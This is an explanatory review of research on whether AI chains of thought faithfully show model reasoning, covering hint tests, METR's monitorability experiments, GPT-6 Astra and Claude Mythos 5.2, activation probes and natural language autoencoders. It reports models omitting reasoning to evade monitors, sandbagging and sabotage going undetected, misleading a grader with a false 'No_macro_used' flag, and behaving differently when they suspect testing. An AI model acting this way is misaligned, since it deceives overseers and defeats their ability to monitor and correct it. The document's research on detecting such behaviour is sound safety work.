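Barez and colleagues object to treating a chain of thought as an explanation. In *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), they estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also regarded them as a way to make models interpretable. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes can cause serious harm, such as medical AI (16 of 42 papers). A doctor who read an invented proof of the kind described above would see a convincing argument but nothing about how the model had reached its answer.

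*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that critics rely too much on hint tests. It argues that calling a chain of thought unfaithful whenever it omits a hint assumes that the model's computation could be neatly written as a series of steps. This is a fair point about omissions, since any short text about a large computation must leave most of it out. It is a weaker response to the reward-hacking results, where the model argued at length for an answer it had learned to pick because of a hint.

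METR asks whether the chain of thought is informative enough to reveal the behaviour an overseer cares about, rather than whether it is complete. It suggests treating the text as a scratchpad for tasks the model cannot do without writing out the steps, rather than as a report to the reader. If a model needs the scratchpad for some reasoning, that reasoning should leave traces there, even if the model does not describe its motives truthfully.

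To test this, METR replaced multiple-choice questions with maths problems that have whole-number answers, which makes lucky guesses unlikely. For each model, it kept only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, and supplied a clue to the answer. Some of the 131 clues gave the number, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. METR also measured how often each model could solve a clue without writing anything first. Because the models often ignored clues, METR firmly instructed them in the prompts to use any they found.

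Another language model, OpenAI's o3, counted a text as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step of working it out. The dream in the earlier example would pass this relaxed standard. METR checked the apparent failures by hand and found three plausibly unfaithful runs among the 21,272 with clues that a model could not solve without writing. Even in those three, the model may have solved the original problem.

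METR then had o3 guess, from only the problem and the model's text, whether the model had used a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used one and 96.2% of those that didn't. Even with the easiest clues, which models often didn't mention, it identified about 99% of the runs that used one, presumably because the texts did not contain a believable solution to a hard problem.

These rates overstate how well the monitor would work in ordinary use. If one run in 1,000 involved misconduct, a monitor with the same accuracy would raise about 38 false alarms for every correct one. METR also notes that the unusual prompts produced unusual texts, which probably made detection easier, and that the two groups of runs involved different problems.

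A researcher could also test a chain of thought by changing whatever it gives as the reason for a decision. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes such a test. Suppose a model writes that it rejected a job applicant for lacking a degree. The researcher adds a degree to the application and runs the model again. The decision should change if the explanation was accurate, and if the model still rejects the applicant, something else was enough to cause the rejection. This test is more demanding than checking for a planted hint, because the model's own explanation determines what the researcher changes.

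Korbak and colleagues (2025) defend monitoring in similar terms to METR but stress that it is fragile. METR says monitoring could fail if models become capable enough to do without the scratchpad, if developers adopt designs that don't have one, or if training pushes the reasoning out of natural language.

### Easy hints and hard tasks

METR's reply to the hint tests depends on the premise that hints too easy to need written reasoning are little evidence of what a model would write on a hard task. Anthropic makes a similar point about the limits of its own study, noting that its tasks were not difficult enough to require a chain of thought.

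Anthropic found that models mentioned hints less often when the questions were harder. This appears to contradict the premise but doesn't, because a harder question doesn't make the hint harder to use. "The answer is A" takes no more working out for a physics problem than for a spelling question. METR tested the premise by varying the difficulty of the clue itself. It also paid people, including a team of experts who spent 119 hours on the task, to look for prompts that would make models hide their reasoning. They got the models to leave out their steps on easy clues but not on hard ones.

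So the premise is well supported for the steps of a calculation. It is less convincing for motives, which may be simple even when the task is hard. Suppose a model audits a company's accounts and ignores a suspicious payment because the prompt says that the reader owns the company. It may need to write out pages of sums, but it can decide to be lenient without writing that down. METR grants that such behaviour, like considering an applicant's background when reviewing a CV, may leave no sign in the text.

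In the clue experiments, working out a clue takes very different steps from solving the maths problem, so a reader can tell from the steps alone that the model used the clue. Many real cases lack this difference. In the audit, honest and dishonest work would involve almost the same calculations, so a text could pass METR's relaxed standard without showing a reader which kind of work the model did. It would help to repeat the experiments with tasks where the hidden purpose changes only one small decision.

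Which tasks count as hard depends on the model, so METR measured difficulty separately for each one, by what it could solve without writing. A clue that one model can only work out in writing may be trivial for its successor, so evidence that the text is informative on a task may not apply to later models.

### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2

In early 2026, the evidence still suggested that models had little control over what they wrote in their chains of thought. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) describes an OpenAI study from March that covered 13 reasoning models and over 13,000 tasks. The models mostly failed to follow simple instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. A model that can't avoid a word on request would probably also struggle to keep a scheme out of its written reasoning.

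OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast, a secondary source, puts Astra's controllability score at 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for Sol. The Stack quotes Astra's system card, which reports significantly lower monitorability "across most output token lengths". If that comparison is between outputs of similar length, the drop is not simply due to Astra writing less.

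When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes went undetected on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that the findings come largely from such instructions, so they show what Astra *can* do rather than what it tends to do. The company found no evidence of steganography, which would mean hiding reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else, so it infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This fits METR's premise, because Astra seems to evade monitors mainly by leaving out reasoning, which works only when the model can do the task without it.

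OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better alignment, which may be right. But if the flags depended partly on reading chains of thought, a model that writes down less incriminating information would also receive fewer of them. Researchers would need to separate the two findings before using the lower flag count as reassurance about the earlier one.

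It is unclear why monitorability fell. *Astra is hard to monitor* points to Astra's much improved ability to complete tasks without any chain of thought. Astra also uses recurrent depth, which in general means passing activations through the same layers several times before the model produces a token. A result from the upper layers can then reach the lower ones without the model writing it down, so we would expect recurrent depth to reduce the need for writing. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* reports OpenAI's position that the loss is mostly or entirely unrelated to recurrent depth, but expresses doubt about it. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who has written that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

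Anthropic has seen a similar change in its own models. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic also considers the model's covert capabilities stronger, but not strong enough to undermine its case that the model is safe. A model can solve a problem silently without hiding anything, just as a person can add two numbers in their head. But once a model can solve a problem this way, METR's argument no longer guarantees that a reader will see the steps.

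Mythos 5.2 also shows that revealing text doesn't always make a model easier to predict. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model expressed suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model except Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying network and matched its rate. That suspicion is important information about the model's state, but it means the model's conduct in the test may be a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere, as Anthropic also concludes.

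## Comparing written reasoning with activations

A hint test can show that a model's written reasoning leaves out an influence on its answer, but not what the model computed instead. To find that out, researchers compare the written reasoning with the activations that produced it.

### Three written calculations

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to find out where Claude 3.5 Haiku got a number in its written working. They compared three cases:

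| Task | What the model wrote | What the graph contains |
|---|---|---|
| √0.64 | The correct value | A path that computes the square root of 64 |
| cos(23423) | A value it claimed to have got from a calculator | No visible calculation |
| cos(23423), after the user suggests a final answer of 4 | 0.8, presented as the cosine | A path that divides the suggested 4 by 5 |

In the third case, the model's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and 0.8 × 5 gives the 4 that the user had suggested. A reader could catch the false claim in the second text, because the model had no calculator. The problem in the third text is harder to catch, since 0.8 is a possible cosine and the multiplication is right.

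The graph for the third case shows that the 0.8 depends on the user's 4 and on the multiplication still to come. To check this in the original model, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the latents for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", and the model's response moved away from 0.8. When they varied the user's suggested answer, the written steps for the cosine problem consistently led to whatever the user had suggested. For the square root problem, the model always gave the square root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct answer, though its written steps sometimes included second-guessing.

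The evidence is weaker for the second case because a graph can miss a computation. The model might have favoured values near 1 and −1, which are the most common cosines. The graphs also don't show why the model used the hint, since the method doesn't explain attention. And the researchers chose artificial prompts for which they could already guess what they would find. These cases show that activations can expose invented working, but not how often models invent it.

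### Reading the answer early

Attribution graphs scale poorly to long texts, so studies of long chains of thought mostly use probes. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways to predict a model's final answer from the beginning of its chain of thought:

- A probe reads the activations up to that point.
- Forced answering cuts the text off and makes the model answer immediately.
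- A monitor, which is another language model, reads the text so far and names the answer it has reached, if any.

If the first two methods succeed much earlier than the monitor, the model is still writing as if undecided when its answer is already available. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than guessing, so the researchers used a probe that learns how much weight to give each earlier token.

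The table shows the difference in how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy changed as the text went on. A value near zero means both improved at about the same rate.

| Model | MMLU (mostly recall) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Forced answering produced the same contrast between easy and hard questions. Difficulty also depends on the model. On MMLU, the probe predicted the full DeepSeek-R1's answer with high accuracy almost from the start of the text. For the smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, its accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half.

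The word "performative" suggests pretence, which these numbers don't establish. The monitor had the option of giving no answer, so a gap would also appear if the text listed considerations before reaching a conclusion, without any pretence.

Models do not always reach an answer early, either. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that must decide whether to act or abstain. It scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, the decision was still about as readable from activations (0.64 to 0.68) as from a text-only baseline (0.631). At the end of the reasoning, the probes' AUROC was 0.976.

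### Why the rest of the text may still matter

A probe that predicts the final answer may be detecting the word the model is about to write rather than a decision, because the activations just before a word have to contain what the model needs to produce it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated these two possibilities using puzzles with several named candidates. They took activations from just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, when the text had not yet named the right one, and trained one probe to predict the next candidate mentioned and another to predict the final answer.

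| Model | Next candidate mentioned | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (baseline 23.4%) | 22.1% (baseline 18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (baseline 24.4%) | 24.0% (baseline 19.2%) |

The probe could read the final answer only when the model was about to write it. In Qwen3.5-4B, its accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named the answer, and 85.7% one token before. The researchers also added an artificial final-answer signal at a tenth of full strength, and the probe detected it, so the low earlier accuracy was not simply due to a weak probe. The probe might still miss an answer that the model represents in some other form.

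This doesn't account for the results on MMLU. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B there, using a probe that drew on the whole text so far, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. The model, task and probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiments, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result.

Even if a probe finds a real early leaning towards the final answer, the text can still matter in two ways. Suppose the early leaning matches the final answer on 85 of 100 questions. On the other 15, the model gave a different answer from the one it first leaned towards, perhaps because of what it wrote. On the 85, it may have used the text to check its first guess, as someone might guess that 18 × 24 is 432 and then multiply it out to make sure.

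Testing whether the written reasoning affects the answer requires changing it. Forced answering cuts the text short, and on easy questions the answer usually stays the same. Boppana and colleagues also stopped the model once their probe predicted the answer with high confidence. This saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. So most of the text on easy questions seems unnecessary for getting the answer right. But the model may still respond to text it doesn't need, for example by changing its answer after finding a mistake.

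Some of the text seems to reflect real uncertainty. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot. Boppana and colleagues got inconsistent results on whether they occurred at the same moment as the shifts, so a sentence like "wait, that's wrong" is better evidence about the response as a whole than about the step where it appears.

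Probing too late creates the opposite problem. As *Why2Speak* points out, activations at the end of a chain of thought may contain information copied from the text, so a probe there that agrees with the model's stated reason doesn't show that the reason existed before the model wrote it down. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) avoids this by probing the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:", before the model has written anything.

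Writing out reasoning can also change a model's activations in useful ways. Chen, Plaat and van Stein gave two small models maths problems and copied a few SAE latents from runs with a chain of thought into runs without one. This made the correct answer more likely in Pythia-2.8B but had no reliable effect in the smaller Pythia-70M. The result suggests that some of the benefit of writing comes through identifiable latents, though the correct answer could become more likely without becoming the model's top answer.

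### Which sentences steer the outcome

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studies the text one sentence at a time to identify the steps that most influence the later reasoning and the final answer. Boppana and colleagues list it among studies that use resampling, in which a model writes many alternative continuations from the same point.

Suppose a model answers B in 90 of 100 continuations that follow a particular sentence. If it answers B in only 40 of 100 when it writes something else in that sentence's place, the sentence strongly affects the answer, but if it still answers B in 88, the sentence has little effect. A probe cannot make this comparison because it reads a single version of the text. Resampling can, but it doesn't show what the sentence changed inside the model.

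Resampling also takes a lot of computation. Boppana and colleagues say that thoroughly analysing even simple behaviours can take too much for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation. It uses one chain of thought and estimates how much each part raises or lowers the probability of later parts. The number of forward passes grows only in proportion to the number of parts.

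### Do activations distinguish kinds of reasoning?

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, tested whether a model's activations differ between the kinds of steps in its written reasoning, such as deduction and arithmetic. They collected 500 to 700 correct solutions per model and dataset, mostly to mathematical problems, and had GPT-5 label each passage as one of eight operations, which also included decomposition (splitting a problem into smaller ones) and recall of a formula.

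Researchers built a direction for each operation by subtracting average activations, then used these directions to classify new passages. Activations from the middle layers distinguished the operations best.

The probe may only detect words typical of an operation, such as "therefore" in a deduction, or typical positions, such as the end for a final answer. To test this, Jeong and colleagues trained classifiers on position alone and on word counts alone. The table shows the average AUROC over the eight operations.

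| Model | Position only | Words only | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

The probe also did well on passages with words typical of a different operation (0.919 for Qwen3-8B) and on comparisons limited to passages from similar positions (0.916 to 0.973). The same token had different activations depending on the operation around it, except in early layers. Blocking attention from the first token of a passage to the 30 tokens before it weakened the signal for the operation, so the model builds that signal partly from the preceding text.

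These controls address an objection from an earlier section, where many supposed reasoning latents turned out to respond to stock phrases. They don't show that the model carries out the operation the text describes. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so any activation that captures what a passage means should help predict them. Word counts are also a weak stand-in for everything a reader can learn from a text. The labels are imperfect too, since GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on only 76.2% of 84 sampled passages.

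Jeong and colleagues also tested passages with factual errors, such as wrong arithmetic, and could distinguish the operations nearly as well (0.955, compared with 0.971 for passages without errors). The type of step identified from the activations can therefore match the text even when the step is wrong. In the invented cosine example, a signal for "arithmetic" would have matched the text without showing that the model was working backwards.

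### Turning activations into sentences

A probe tests only for properties that researchers have chosen in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead train a model to describe activations in ordinary language. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

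- The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a short explanation of it.
- The reconstructor receives only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation.

Training minimises the same reconstruction error as in a sparse autoencoder, but with text in place of the latents. The reconstructor learns directly from this error, while the verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. If one explanation of an activation leads to an error of 0.3 and another leads to 0.5, training makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations like the first.

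A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this stage, the reconstructions explained about 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the prompt also included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, while the NLA's explanations did. The researchers then edited the explanations to say that even numbers carried a penalty, and rebuilt activations from the original and edited versions. Adding the difference between the two to the model's activation at one token made odd answers much more common than adding a random vector did. The explanations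 had therefore identified something that could influence the answer.

### Awareness of being tested

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In the published example, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a possible test. The NLA's explanations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

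To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model check the explanations for signs that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. They counted a response as showing awareness if they found even one sign. By this measure, more than 5% of responses showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, Opus 4.6 never mentioned being tested.

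Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the NLA indicated awareness in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions while coding, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure was below 1% in real claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for training.

Counting a response as aware after a single sign makes false alarms more likely. If the checker wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, about 5% of responses with 50 explanations each would contain at least one false flag. The low rate in real conversations suggests that such errors are rare, but they could be more common in tests, where contrived scenarios may lead the verbalizer to mention testing. The SWE-bench figure may also reflect something milder than suspicion, since some explanations only named the benchmark.

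The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, the model mentioned being tested more often than the NLA detected it, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response that contains thousands.

Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when the belief should have. They built a steering vector for the concept of being tested without using the NLA, by comparing activations on a prompt that announced a test with those on a matched prompt. Adding the vector increased measured awareness on all six evaluations, and subtracting it reduced awareness. They also made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, and measured awareness fell or stayed the same in each, though several of the differences were within the noise.

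The steering result is more convincing than the realistic-prompt result, because a realistic prompt gives both the model less reason to suspect a test and the verbalizer less reason to guess that there is one. Both checks come from the Anthropic team that developed the method, so an outside replication would strengthen the evidence considerably.

Outside evidence suggests that a model can act on such awareness without writing it down. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use more type hints (labels for the kinds of data in Python code) when a task looked like a test. They then resampled the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. One model still used type hints 7.0% more often in tests, and a smaller one used them 65.3% more often. Because the researchers had deliberately trained this habit,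 the result shows that it can persist without a detectable mention of a test in the reasoning, but it doesn't show that ordinary models have the habit.

A model's written awareness that it is being tested can affect its behaviour too. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes an OpenAI and Apollo Research study of earlier reasoning models. Removing mentions of being tested from the models' reasoning raised the rate of covert actions, and adding mentions lowered it.

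### When the explanation is itself invented

An NLA's explanation is also written by a language model, so it can be unfaithful in the same ways as a chain of thought. Training rewards explanations that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. The model that writes the explanations and the reconstructor could also learn a code in which the wording carries information that a human reader would miss.

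Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the explanations' ordinary meaning.

Invented details are a much bigger problem. For the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, one explanation included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the claims about a text's themes in explanations from Opus 4.6's NLA are plausible, compared with 28% of claims about people, places and other named things, and 24% of claims about details.

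Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. They advise readers to look for repeated themes. Their measure of test awareness is less strict than this advice, because it requires only one explanation out of 50.

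These accuracy figures cover only claims about the input text, which anyone can check. The accuracy of claims about the model's reasoning might be higher or lower.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can reconstruct activations well without explaining them truthfully. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by changing the summaries used in the first stage of training. After full training, the NLA that started with normal summaries explained 70% of the variance in the activations. The one that started with deliberately false summaries explained 68%, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning also reduced the share of plausible claims in the normal NLA from 21% to 7.6%.

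One possible reason is that the false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the last token, explained 67% of the variance. A few true words may therefore be enough for a good score, whether or not the rest of the explanation is true. The experiment used one small model and relatively little data, and the explanations from Opus 4.6's NLA are far more plausible. But that NLA also reconstructs activations less accurately, which is further evidence that more accurate reconstruction doesn't always mean truer explanations.

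The verbalizer's explanations may also reflect its own training. Anthropic tested NLAs on a model that researchers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in reward models. Automated auditors with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. The verbalizer started as a copy of that model, so some of its explanations may have come from its own weights and not from the activation it was describing. That is a problem for someone who wants to know what the model was computing at a particular token, but not for an auditor who only wants to find the motive.

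### Which mismatches these studies show

The evidence is strongest for omission, where written reasoning leaves out some of the model's thinking. The previous section covered planted hints, and the NLA results add unspoken thoughts about tests and graders. In one case, an instruction during training told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA's explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader, which the model's written reasoning never mentioned. The false value can be checked in the code, but the evidence for the motive comes only from the NLA.

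The clearest case of invented reasoning is the calculation with the user's hint, where changing the hint changed the value the model gave as the cosine. The evidence for that case is good, but it comes from one model and a handful of artificial prompts. The early-answer probes don't add to this evidence, because written reasoning can be unnecessary without being false.

Models can also reason without words, as they often seem to do on easy questions. This is a mismatch only if the text gives a different account of where the answer came from. In another test, researchers rigged a code tool to return 492, and a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with it. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. An attribution graph showed that latents for "ends with 91" were already active while the model read the question, and that the model attended more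 strongly to this early result than to the tool's. A user who had asked for the tool's result would wrongly assume that 491 came from the tool.
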